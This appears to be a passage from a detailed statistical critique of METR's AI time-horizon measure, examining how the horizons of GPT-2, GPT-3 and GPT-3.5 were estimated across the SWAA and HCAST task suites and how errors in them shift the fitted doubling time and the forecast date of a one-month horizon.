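One could argue that the format hardly matters because GPT-3 would have failed almost all of these tasks under any prompt, and the programming results support this. The original davinci solved none of the HumanEval problems, though this might be a format failure, since it was given no worked examples. With three examples, it still solved only 4.6% of MBPP problems. On a Russian version of HumanEval, MERA reports a success rate of 0.5% for davinci-002, rising to 3.7% with several tries at each problem. None of these tests involves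 a scaffold. A model that can rarely write one short function is not going to debug a simulation or convert a set of data files.

GPT-3.5's substitute solves 61% of HumanEval problems and was trained to follow instructions, but it completed just 1% of HCAST in the same scaffold, so davinci-002 should fail too. GPT-4 scores only five points higher on HumanEval, yet it completed 23% of HCAST. Some of this jump must come from GPT-4's better reasoning, which a test of short functions may not measure. Some may come from GPT-4 being better at working in a scaffold, in which case GPT-3.5's 1% also understates what it could do.

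The strongest evidence against the reply comes from factual questions rather than programming tasks. HCAST's shortest tasks include looking up simple facts on Wikipedia. davinci answered 61.5% of TriviaQA questions from memory, with one worked example to show the format. If HCAST's questions are at all similar, a GPT-3 model that could submit its best guess should get some of them right. An HCAST score of 0.00 suggests that davinci-002 rarely managed this, and the command format is the most likely cause.

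On this evidence, a fairer test would probably have given GPT-3 a few successes on the shortest HCAST tasks and almost none on the rest. That would barely change its horizon. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 85%, 72%, 58% and 45% of questions that take people 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, respectively. It would average 65%, like davinci-002, and METR's formula would give it a horizon of about 12 seconds. Adding the same failures as in the GPT-2 examples, on tasks of about four minutes and longer, would lower the horizon to just under 10 seconds. If the model instead completed 5% of the four-minute tasks, the horizon would be about 11 seconds.

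The zeros shorten this model's horizon because its 50% point is at the long end of the SWAA range. They lengthened the horizons of the GPT-2-like models because those models' 50% points are at the short end. But replacing complete failure with a 5% success rate changes this model's horizon by less than a quarter of a doubling, while a ten-point error in the SWAA score changes it by 0.7 doublings. The choice of substitute therefore affects GPT-3's place in the trend more than the scaffold does.

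### Why METR kept the old values

The early models were among the 19 that METR skipped in the enlarged suite, out of 33 that had horizons under the old one. Besides the changes the scaffold would have needed, METR's reasons were that developers had withdrawn some models and that others were far behind the leading models when they came out.

Keeping the old values probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since the enlarged suite has no new SWAA questions. METR could have run davinci-002 on the new tasks without adapting the scaffold by using the old platform, as it did with an early GPT-4 model and o1-preview before they became unavailable. Davinci-002 would probably have scored zero again on those tasks.

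A repeat with a better prompt would have been more useful, but it may no longer be possible. OpenAI lists davinci-002 as deprecated, and LLM Reference gives its retirement date as 28 September 2026. If that date is correct, davinci-002 has been retired, as the original GPT-3 was, and nobody outside OpenAI can still test either model.

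## GPT-3.5: a horizon in the gap between two kinds of test

METR tested few tasks with lengths near GPT-3.5's horizon of 36.3 seconds. The model scored 95% on SWAA and 1% on HCAST, so its success rate drops below one half somewhere between the task lengths of the two suites. Kwa and colleagues aimed for SWAA questions that take people 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes. They acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons inside it. No other model in the series has a horizon between 15 seconds and a minute.

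Both scores are close to the end of their scale, so few of the results are informative. A score of 95% on 66 questions means failing about three, and 1% on 97 tasks means completing one. Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for messiness, meaning features such as unclear feedback or irreversible mistakes, and GPT-3.5 completed none of the messier ones.

### Fitting a curve across the gap

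Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly at 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. It completes 4% of tasks that take about 4 minutes, and none that take 17 minutes, 68 minutes or 4.5 hours. It therefore averages 95% on the short questions and 1% on the long tasks, like GPT-3.5. As in the GPT-2 examples, the long tasks have three times the total weight of the short questions.

The table compares these results with the predictions of several curves. The last column is the weighted sum that METR's fit maximises, so a number closer to zero means a better fit.

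| Curve | 50% horizon | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 16 s | 4 min | 17 min | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4% | 0% | |
| METR's formula | 30 seconds | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 3% | 0% | −1.53 |
| METR's formula, best fit | 43 seconds | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 5% | 0% | −1.46 |
| METR's formula | 60 seconds | 100% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 8% | 1% | −1.52 |
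| Steady failure rate, best fit | 60 seconds | 98% | 95% | 91% | 83% | 5% | 0% | −1.39 |
| 95% ceiling | 60 seconds | 95% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 4% | 0% | −1.32 |
| 95% ceiling | 2 minutes | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 4% | 0% | −1.30 |

METR's formula fits best with a horizon of 43 seconds, but 30 and 60 seconds are nearly as good. A common statistical rule keeps any value whose sum is within 1.92 of the maximum, provided each unit of weight stands for one independent question. The example's weights add up to 16, while METR's add up to roughly 70. If we scale the example up to match, every horizon from 20 to 100 seconds passes the rule, which is a fivefold range, or more than two doublings.

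The other curves have different shapes. With a steady failure rate, the model is equally likely to go wrong in each second of work, so its success rate halves with every 60 seconds added to a task's length. With a ceiling, the model fails 5% of tasks however short they are, and fails more often only when tasks become too long for it. The ceiling curve fits the invented results almost perfectly with any horizon from two minutes to nearly four, because the example has no tasks between 16 seconds and 4 minutes to show where the success rate drops.

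METR's formula assumes that success approaches 100% on very short tasks, so it treats a model that misses 5% of them as one whose success rate is already falling as tasks get longer. This gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of well under a minute. That may be right if the model's few mistakes were mostly on the longer SWAA questions. If it missed questions of all lengths because it lacked some piece of knowledge, a formula with a ceiling below 100% would fit better, and the horizon could be several times longer.

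METR has tried similar alternatives, including a ceiling of 99.5% and a more flexible version of the failure-rate curve. Both predicted left-out results about as well as the standard formula. But METR ran this comparison only on models from GPT-4 onwards, most of which have tasks on both sides of their horizon. There is little evidence to favour one curve over another for GPT-3.5.

The slope of GPT-3.5's published curve also suggests a poor fit. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an online post about METR's measure, puts the ratio of the model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon at 3.49. In METR's formula this ratio is 4^(1/β), where β is the slope, so β is about 1.1. This value is approximate because the post's author found some apparent rounding errors in the commenter's numbers. With this slope and a horizon of 36.3 seconds, the curve predicts success rates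 of 89% at 5.5 seconds, 71% at 16 seconds and 11% at four minutes.

GPT-3.5's real results seem to drop more sharply than that. The old penalty on steep curves probably contributed to the difference, but correcting it may not change the horizon much. In the invented example, the best slope is about 1.7, and lowering it to 1.1 only reduces the horizon from 43 seconds to 40.

### What else changes between the two suites

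GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were both tested with a simple prompt on SWAA and the agent scaffold on HCAST, but any problem with the scaffold affects GPT-3.5's horizon more than GPT-3's. If a better scaffold let the invented model complete 20% of the four-minute tasks instead of 4%, its horizon would rise from 43 seconds to about 75 seconds.

A 20% success rate is plausible for a model that answered 87% of TriviaQA questions from memory, since some of HCAST's shortest tasks are factual lookups. But METR's four-minute tasks may be much harder than trivia questions, and nobody has published a run of GPT-3.5 in an adapted scaffold.

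Another difference is that a SWAA question takes one step, while an HCAST task usually takes many, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. Suppose a model gets each 5.5-second step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error. A four-minute task has about 44 steps, so the model completes it with probability 0.95^44, or about 10%. On a ten-minute task, the probability is below 1%.

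A fall from 95% to 1% is therefore not evidence of a fault in the tests. Longer tasks are harder partly because they have more steps, and a time horizon is supposed to reflect this. But the calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs of a late-2023 version of GPT-4, they attributed 12 to the model repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a later model, the figure was 2 out of 32. SWAA does not test recovery from mistakes at all, so it is a weak guide to what GPT-3.5 could do on tasks of a minute or more.

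### Two clocks

METR also measured human time differently on the two sides of the gap. It timed SWAA with a web app that excluded reading the general instructions, while HCAST times include reading the task's instructions and submitting the answer. METR employees answered the SWAA questions, and outside contractors did the HCAST tasks.

The overhead of seconds to tens of seconds in METR's usual set-up hardly matters on an hour-long task, but it can be longer than a SWAA question itself. If SWAA questions were timed on the HCAST clock instead of in the web app, 20 seconds of overhead would raise GPT-2's horizon from 2.4 seconds to about 22, or more than three doublings, and GPT-3's from 8.9 seconds to about 29, or 1.7 doublings. With only 5 seconds of overhead, the increases would be 1.6 and 0.6 doublings.

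GPT-3.5's horizon depends on both suites, so adding a constant to it is not enough. If we add 20 seconds to the four short questions in the invented example, leave the long tasks as they are, and fit METR's formula again, the horizon rises from 43 seconds to about 80, nearly one doubling.

On the HCAST clock, all three early horizons are therefore too short, GPT-2's by the most. For GPT-2, this error could easily outweigh the correction for guessing, which shortened its horizon by less than a factor of two under the more realistic assumptions. Using one clock throughout would also make the long-run trend less steep.

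HCAST's way of timing tasks may not be the right one, since finding out how to submit an answer is not part of the job that the task represents. METR could instead subtract the overhead from the HCAST times. Instructions and submission took 25–75% of the time in the recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, and subtracting that share would cut GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes to between 1.4 and 4 minutes. Either correction brings GPT-4's horizon closer to those of the early models.

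The choice of people probably widens the difference. METR says its human times are likely longer than an expert would need, because the people it timed had much less context than someone doing similar work in their own job. SWAA questions, such as picking a shell script out of four files, need no such context. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Most of that gap must come from knowing the code, so METR staff had a much smaller advantage on SWAA, if any.

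One bias goes the other way. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who finish a hard task tend to be the faster ones. This hardly matters on SWAA, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 did. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the times for long tasks to be too short, especially for the longest ones. This makes recent models' horizons too short, but it should matter less for tasks of a few minutes, where the overhead matters most.

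### The jump at the join

Kwa and colleagues note a drop in success rates between the SWAA questions, all under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, all over a minute, although they consider the overall fit "fairly good". HCAST's format would produce such a drop if it made tasks harder for models than their length alone would. The difference in how the two suites measure human times does not explain the drop, and probably hides part of it. SWAA times are too short compared with HCAST times, so measuring both the same way would bring the suites closer together in task length and make the drop between them steeper.

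A reader of *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique of the measure, fitted a straight line to the average success rate of all models on each task, with and without SWAA. The success rate fell by 7.2 percentage points for each doubling of task length with SWAA, and by 7.6 without it. The line was therefore slightly less steep with SWAA, but it should have been clearly steeper if models did much worse on HCAST for reasons unrelated to length.

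Without SWAA, the line explained 51% of the variation in the data instead of 83%. A METR researcher replied that a drop is natural when the range of task lengths is smaller, because length then has less variation to explain. He gave the example of a test in which every task takes 47 minutes, where length could explain none of the variation.

The same reader got a different result with a more flexible S-shaped curve, whose upper limit could take any value. Fitted to HCAST and RE-Bench alone, the curve levelled off at a success rate of about 70% for short tasks. With SWAA included, it levelled off slightly above 100%. So one would not have predicted how well models do on SWAA from the longer tasks alone. But HCAST has few tasks of one to four minutes, which makes the upper limit hard to estimate, and the reader had a language model do the calculations and did not check them closely.

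Neither result settles the question for GPT-3.5. Both use averages over many models, most of which were released after GPT-4 and get nearly every SWAA question right. A jump that halves a weak model's success rate on one-minute tasks might barely show in such an average.

The choice of tasks can matter a lot just above the gap, as the changes in GPT-4's horizon show. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 (0.6 doublings), and its estimate for the late-2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 (1.2 doublings). The change of platform cannot explain the first GPT-4's drop, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with its old platform. GPT-3.5 kept its old value, so its distance from GPT-4 in the combined series shrank from 3.2 doublings to 2.5.

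### How short tasks affect the newest models

Short tasks can also distort the horizons of models that find them easy. In METR's formula, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the sum by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens a strong model's horizon.

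METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon on METR's chart, by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops.

No other model's 50% horizon dropped much. METR says this is because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 failed few long tasks, so the short tasks have more influence over where its fitted curve crosses 50%. The same problem probably affects later models with longer horizons, unless METR adds longer tasks.

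Mistakes on SWAA seem to contribute little to Opus 4.6's three-hour difference, since METR's results change by less than 10% without those questions. The mistakes that matter are more likely to be on HCAST tasks of 1 to 15 minutes.

The 10% figure does not apply to GPT-3.5 or its predecessors. METR's post fits 20 models, from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex, and all of them complete enough HCAST tasks to have a horizon without SWAA. Without it, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have no successes, and GPT-3.5 would have only its 1% success rate on HCAST. That is enough to show that GPT-3.5's horizon is shorter than most HCAST tasks, but not whether it is 5 seconds or 50.

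## The fitted trend with the early models moved or removed

Leaving out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 makes METR's trend steeper. On the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165. Errors in the three early horizons can change the doubling time by a month or more, and raising those horizons makes the trend flatter.

### METR's published fits

The first four rows of the table come from two versions of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The rest come from METR's January 2026 announcement of its enlarged suite. A dash means METR gives no interval.

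| Fit | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, first version | 2019 to February 2025 | 212 days | 171–249 |
| Paper, first version, without SWAA | 2023 to February 2025 | 191 days | – |
| Paper, current version | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Paper, current version, without SWAA | 2023 to April 2025 | 172 days | – |
| TH1 | 2019 to November 2025 | 195.8 days | 162–223 |
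| TH1 | from 2023 | 165.3 days | 129–211 |
| TH1 | from 2024 | 108.9 days | – |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values for the early models | 2019 to November 2025 | 196.5 days | – |
| TH1.1 | from 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 |
| TH1.1 | from 2024 | 88.6 days | – |

The paper's doubling time of 207 days differs from METR's later 196 days because METR added models. The paper's figure covers models up to o3, released in April 2025. The January 2026 figure includes five more models that set a record when they came out: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through METR's original horizons gives 213 days for the models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 208 days with o3 added, and 196 days with the other five as well. These results are within a day of the published 212, 207 and 196, so a change of method isn't needed to explain the difference.

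Adding o3 also weakened a check that Kwa and colleagues had used to support the early part of the trend. They fitted a line to models from 2023 onwards, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and asked whether it agreed with the line for all years. In the first version of the paper, the doubling time was 191 days from 2023 onwards and 212 days for all years, and they called the rates consistent to within 11%. With o3, the doubling times became 172 and 207 days. In the current version, they say that recent growth may be about 20% faster, although the difference is still within the margin of error.

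That check drops both the early models and the later models' SWAA results. Removing only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from the paper's data gives a doubling time of about 190 days, so about half of the gap between 207 and 172 days has some other cause, such as the missing SWAA results or the near-leading models that Kwa and colleagues included in the check. METR's 165.3 days is a cleaner comparison, because removing the three early models from the data behind its 195.8 days gives exactly that number.

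The fits that start in 2024 are the least reliable. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, points out that METR's first estimate of a speed-up in 2024 depended on only six data points.

All of these figures predate METR's correction of the penalty on steep curves. Suppose the correction cut the five latest horizons in the TH1 series by 20%, the largest effect in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and left the rest unchanged. The doubling time for all years would rise from 196 to 200 days, and the doubling time from 2023 onward would rise from 165 to 177 days.

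METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. These tasks help to measure the newest models, but they cannot improve the estimates for the early ones, because a model that fails nearly every task longer than a minute will fail these too.

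The same article gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is the TH1.1 rate since 2023, which leaves out the early models, so anyone quoting a METR doubling time needs to say which years it covers.

### How far one model can move the line

Let x be a model's release date and y the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, so that one unit of y is one doubling. The slope of the least-squares line, in doublings per year, is

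b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date. If an error raises one model's horizon by d doublings, only one term in the numerator changes. The slope therefore changes by

d(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Statisticians call a point's power to move the line its leverage. Leverage depends on how far the point's date is from the average date, not on how accurate the measured horizon is. A model released on the average date has no effect on the slope, however wrong its measured horizon is.

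The average date of the paper's twelve models is in mid-July 2023, and the squared distances from that date sum to 43.4 when time is measured in years. The last column below shows how the 207-day doubling time would change if METR had found one model's horizon to be twice as long.

| Model | Release date | Years from average | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | −4.42 | 220 days |
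| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | −3.13 | 216 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | −1.34 | 211 days |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | −0.34 | 208 days |
| GPT-4, November version | 6 November 2023 | +0.31 | 206 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | +0.82 | 205 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 20 June 2024 | +0.93 | 205 days |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | +1.16 | 204 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | +1.27 | 204 days |
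| o1 | 5 December 2024 | +1.39 | 203 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | +1.61 | 203 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | +1.75 | 202 days |

GPT-2 accounts for 45% of the sum of squared distances, and the three early models account for 72%. An error in GPT-2's horizon moves the line two and a half times as far as an equal error in o3's. GPT-3.5 affects the line much less than GPT-2 and GPT-3 do, even though its horizon may be the hardest of the three to estimate. In the invented example with GPT-3.5's scores, any horizon from 20 to 100 seconds fitted acceptably. The doubling time is 204 days with GPT-3.5 at one end of that range and 212 days with it at the other.

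The distances in the third column add up to zero, so an error common to all the horizons does not change the slope. This is why many criticisms of METR's measure apply far more to its horizons than to its doubling times.

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although the number often comes from a few successful attempts or from a researcher's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

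A simple calculation explains part of that stability. Most failed attempts were on HCAST and RE-Bench, so counting them might raise only the later horizons. If it raised every horizon from GPT-4 onwards by 47% and left the early ones unchanged, the effect on the doubling time would be the same as lowering the three early models by 0.56 doublings each. The formula then gives a doubling time of 195 days, only 6% shorter than 207.

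ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the published data. If it did, the human times on those tasks are too short relative to the times on easier ones, and correcting them would change the doubling time. The early models have a similar but more extreme problem, because METR used different people and a different timing method for their questions.

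### Moving the early horizons

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a note for METR that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's time horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. The formula makes this easy to check.

A doubling time of 207 days is 1.764 doublings per year. Moving GPT-2 from 2.4 seconds to 0.5 is a change of −2.26 doublings, so the slope changes by

−2.26 × (−4.42) / 43.4 = +0.230

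The new slope is 1.994 doublings per year, or one doubling every 183 days. If GPT-2's time horizon is set to 3 seconds, which is 0.32 doublings above its published value, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 211 days.

The next table does this for the errors from the sections on the three early models. Each row starts again from the published values.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
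| None | 207 days |
| GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds | 183 days |
| GPT-2 at 1.4 seconds (correcting for guessing) | 198 days |
| GPT-2 at 3 seconds | 211 days |
| GPT-3 at 5.5 seconds (a weaker original model) | 201 days |
| 10 seconds added to all three horizons | 255 days |
| 20 seconds added to all three horizons | 282 days |
| All three horizons four times as long | 270 days |

Kwa's claim holds up fairly well within the range he chose. The slope is about 15% steeper at 0.5 seconds than at 3 seconds, and both doubling times are well inside the paper's interval of 166 to 240 days. "One doubling every six to seven months" is a fair description of either.

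However, the range extends more than two doublings below GPT-2's published value and only a third of a doubling above it, and a larger upward correction is quite possible. Adding 20 seconds of timing overhead to GPT-2's horizon, as on the HCAST clock, would by itself lengthen the doubling time to 254 days.

Kwa's claim also concerns a single model, and some errors affect all three. Removing GPT-2's lucky guesses and replacing GPT-3's substitute with a weaker model both steepen the trend, and together they give a doubling time of 193 days. Then adding ten seconds of overhead to all three horizons raises the doubling time to 249 days. The overhead outweighs the other corrections because ten seconds is several times GPT-2's horizon.

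These results fall outside the paper's interval but don't contradict it. The interval comes from resampling, and every resampled data set still has SWAA times measured one way and HCAST times measured another, so the interval cannot reflect that difference.

In the same note, Kwa argues that even an error in human times that grows with task length would change the doubling time little, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. This is right if the error grows steadily across that range. If human times on the longest tasks were too short by half compared with the shortest, the tasks would span 14.3 doublings instead of 13.3, and the doubling time would fall from 207 to about 193 days. A fixed overhead is different because nearly all of its effect is on the shortest tasks, where the two models with the most leverage are.

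If METR instead subtracted the overhead from the HCAST times, the early horizons would stay roughly the same and those of the GPT-4 generation would fall. Halving the horizons of both GPT-4 versions and GPT-4o changes the doubling time only from 207 to 209 days, because all three models came out within a year of the average release date. Kwa's claim therefore looks better if task times should exclude the overhead. Most errors in a single early value would change the doubling time for all years only slightly, but that doubling time could be 20% or more too short if the times people need for ordinary tasks should include the overhead.

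### Why removing the early models steepens the trend

The fitted line becomes steeper when METR removes the early horizons. If those horizons are too low, one might expect it to become flatter, because horizons that are too low at the start of a series make the line too steep.

Growth among the early models was slower than what came later. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the horizon doubled 3.9 times in 1,125 days, or once every 287 days. From 2023 onwards it doubled every 165 days on the same set of tasks. If we extend the line for the models from 2023 backwards, it gives these horizons on the three early release dates:

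| Model | Horizon on the extended line | Published horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

GPT-3.5 is almost exactly on the extended line, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 are well above it. Including those two raises the left end of the fitted line and so flattens it. Their horizons may be lower than a fair measurement would give and still be too high to fit the later trend.

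Raising the early horizons would move GPT-2 and GPT-3 further above the extended line and flatten the trend for all years. The trend from 2023 would stay the same because it doesn't include the early models. Subtracting the overhead from HCAST times lowers the first models in the trend from 2023, which makes that trend steeper. The table shows both corrections in METR's TH1 data up to November 2025.

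| Correction | Doubling time, all years | Doubling time, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 days | 165 days |
| 10 seconds added to the early horizons | 230 days | 165 days |
| Early horizons four times as long | 243 days | 165 days |
| Horizons of both GPT-4 versions and GPT-4o halved | 194 days | 139 days |

Both ways of putting the task times on the same basis increase the difference between the full trend and the recent one. The difference would disappear only if GPT-2's estimated horizon were seven times too long and GPT-3's three to four times too long. The corrections for guessing and for the substitute model do shorten the horizons, but each by less than a factor of two.

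METR could hardly measure a horizon of 0.35 seconds, because its shortest SWAA questions take people about a second. Such a value would come entirely from extending GPT-2's curve below the shortest question. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes. Extrapolating back from there at one doubling every 131 days gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to read a question.

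Dropping the early models also makes the fit depend more on the earliest models that remain. In the fit from 2023 on, these are the two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons both fell when METR enlarged its task suite. Changing only those two horizons in the TH1 data shortens that fit's doubling time from 165 to 145 days, more than half of the way to the TH1.1 figure of 131. The same change shortens the doubling time for all years only from 196 to 194 days. This helps explain why METR's long-run figure hardly changed in January 2026 while its recent one changed a lot.

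Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. On the fitted curve, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. A small change in a model's ability, or in the choice of tasks, can therefore move a horizon in that range by many minutes, which may be why GPT-4's horizon is so hard to settle.

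Fithian's result also affects how to read the speed of the recent trend. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as a tenfold increase. The fit from 2023 starts with models in the flat stretch, so some of its steepness may come from the scale itself. The early models' horizons lie below this stretch.

The time horizons of the newest models are also uncertain. Kwa, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, notes that the human times for most of the longest tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. In the enlarged suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

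With TH1, the interval for the doubling time from 2023 runs from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. With TH1.1, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes it. The TH1.1 result makes a difference in pace more credible, but the comparison is not a formal test, because the two fits share most of their models and neither interval accounts for errors in timing. Researchers also disagree about whether the difference reflects a real change in AI progress or a change in what METR measured.

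### The date of a one-month horizon

METR often summarizes its trend by the date when the horizon would reach one month of work, which it counts as 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues use o1 to show why this date depends heavily on the slope. o1's horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a month, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If that horizon were half as long, the date would come one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If each doubling took twice as long, the date would come 4.8 years later.

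Extending the fitted line for the paper's twelve models gives July 2029. Setting GPT-2's horizon to 0.5 seconds moves the date to December 2028, and setting it to 3 seconds moves it to September 2029. Making all three early horizons four times as long delays it to January 2031. The first version of the paper gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031, so errors in three horizons of under a minute can move the date across nearly all of that range.

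But the leading models are now well ahead of that line. It predicts a horizon of about 2.4 hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but METR estimates 12 hours for that model. Going from 12 hours to a one-month horizon takes only 3.8 doublings, so adding ten days to the doubling time delays the one-month date by 38 days, compared with 80 days when starting from o1.

| Doubling time used | One-month horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 |
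|---|---|
| 88.6 days (TH1.1 from 2024) | January 2027 |
| 130.8 days (TH1.1 from 2023) | June 2027 |
| 165.3 days (TH1 from 2023) | October 2027 |
| 183 days (paper, GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds) | January 2028 |
| 196.5 days (TH1.1, all years) | February 2028 |
| 207 days (paper, as published) | April 2028 |
| 211 days (paper, GPT-2 at 3 seconds) | April 2028 |
| 255 days (paper, 10 seconds added to early horizons) | September 2028 |
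| 270 days (paper, early horizons four times as long) | November 2028 |

Kwa's two values for GPT-2 now give dates about three months apart. Leaving out the early models makes a bigger difference. With TH1.1, it moves the date eight months earlier, from February 2028 to June 2027.

The starting point is at least as uncertain as the slope. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. At the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, horizons would reach one month in October 2026 if the model's true horizon is 66 hours, and in October 2028 if it is 5 hours.

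## The dispute over whether early and later models share one trend

A single doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is useful for forecasting only if early and later models follow the same trend. Readers began arguing about this online when METR published its first results in March 2025, and outside analysts have since searched the data for a break in the trend. The break they found is in early 2024, two years after GPT-3.5.

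### Did the industry change after GPT-3.5?

Thane Ruthenis, a commenter in that online discussion, found METR's straight line suspicious because each model had improved on the last for a different reason. GPT-3 was larger, for example, while o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also built GPT-2 and GPT-3 when AI companies had much less money and were not yet racing each other, before the boom that followed GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. Ruthenis concluded that these two models can't belong to the same pattern as the later ones, and that the trend is much cleaner without them, with a doubling time of about 130 days.

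Other commenters replied that steady trends can continue through such changes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades while the technology behind it changed. One commenter added that computing power and staff had grown about as fast in 2019–2023 as in 2024. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models doubles every 6 to 10 months. If the inputs grow exponentially, the results might too, whatever causes each advance.

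If Ruthenis is right, horizons should have grown slowly up to GPT-3.5 and quickly afterwards. The table shows how fast horizons grew between selected models, based on METR's TH1 values.

| From | To | Days between releases | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 469 | 1.9 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | 656 | 2.0 | 323 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 364 | 3.2 | 115 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 426 | 0.8 | 554 |
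| GPT-4o | o3 | 338 | 3.4 | 101 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 1.6 | 137 |

The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 fits the argument, but some of it may come from the change of test, because METR's evidence switches from SWAA to HCAST at exactly that point. The next row doesn't fit, because growth nearly stopped for 14 months in the middle of the boom, and sustained fast growth only began in mid-2024.

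No single row is strong evidence. A METR researcher pointed out in a related discussion that chance can easily shift one model's horizon by a factor of two, for example if the model works badly with METR's scaffold. Such errors average out only over many models.

Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 doesn't make the trend line fit much better either. A line through the paper's other ten models has a doubling time of about 175 days, and the typical distance between a model and the line falls only from 0.56 doublings to 0.49. The models farthest from this line are the first GPT-4, well above it, and GPT-4o, well below it.

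Ruthenis also said that o3, which seemed to break the trend, is roughly on it if GPT-2 and GPT-3 are left out. This is partly true. A line fitted to the eleven models before o3 predicts a horizon of 47 minutes for it, and leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 raises the prediction to 57 minutes, but METR measured 94 minutes.

Errors in the early values greatly affect this argument. If GPT-2's horizon is set to 1.4 seconds to correct for guessing, the doubling time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 is 239 days. Adding ten seconds of timing overhead to both models' horizons lengthens it to 592 days. Ruthenis's case for a slow early period is much stronger if SWAA times should include the overhead that HCAST times do.

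### Does a recent test favour recent models?

Another commenter described an effect called temporal decay. If a test consists only of recent material, the oldest models will do worst and the newest best, even if every model was equally good by the standards of its own day. The commenter offered this as an example of how a trend over time can arise, and did not claim that it affects METR's tasks.

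If temporal decay matters here, GPT-2 should do worse on questions about newer tools than on equally short questions about old ones. METR hasn't published this comparison, but the sample SWAA questions suggest the effect is small. They involve picking out which file is a shell script or which one probably contains a password, and a programmer could have done that long before 2019. GPT-3's time horizon should be somewhat less affected, because its substitute, davinci-002, was trained on newer text.

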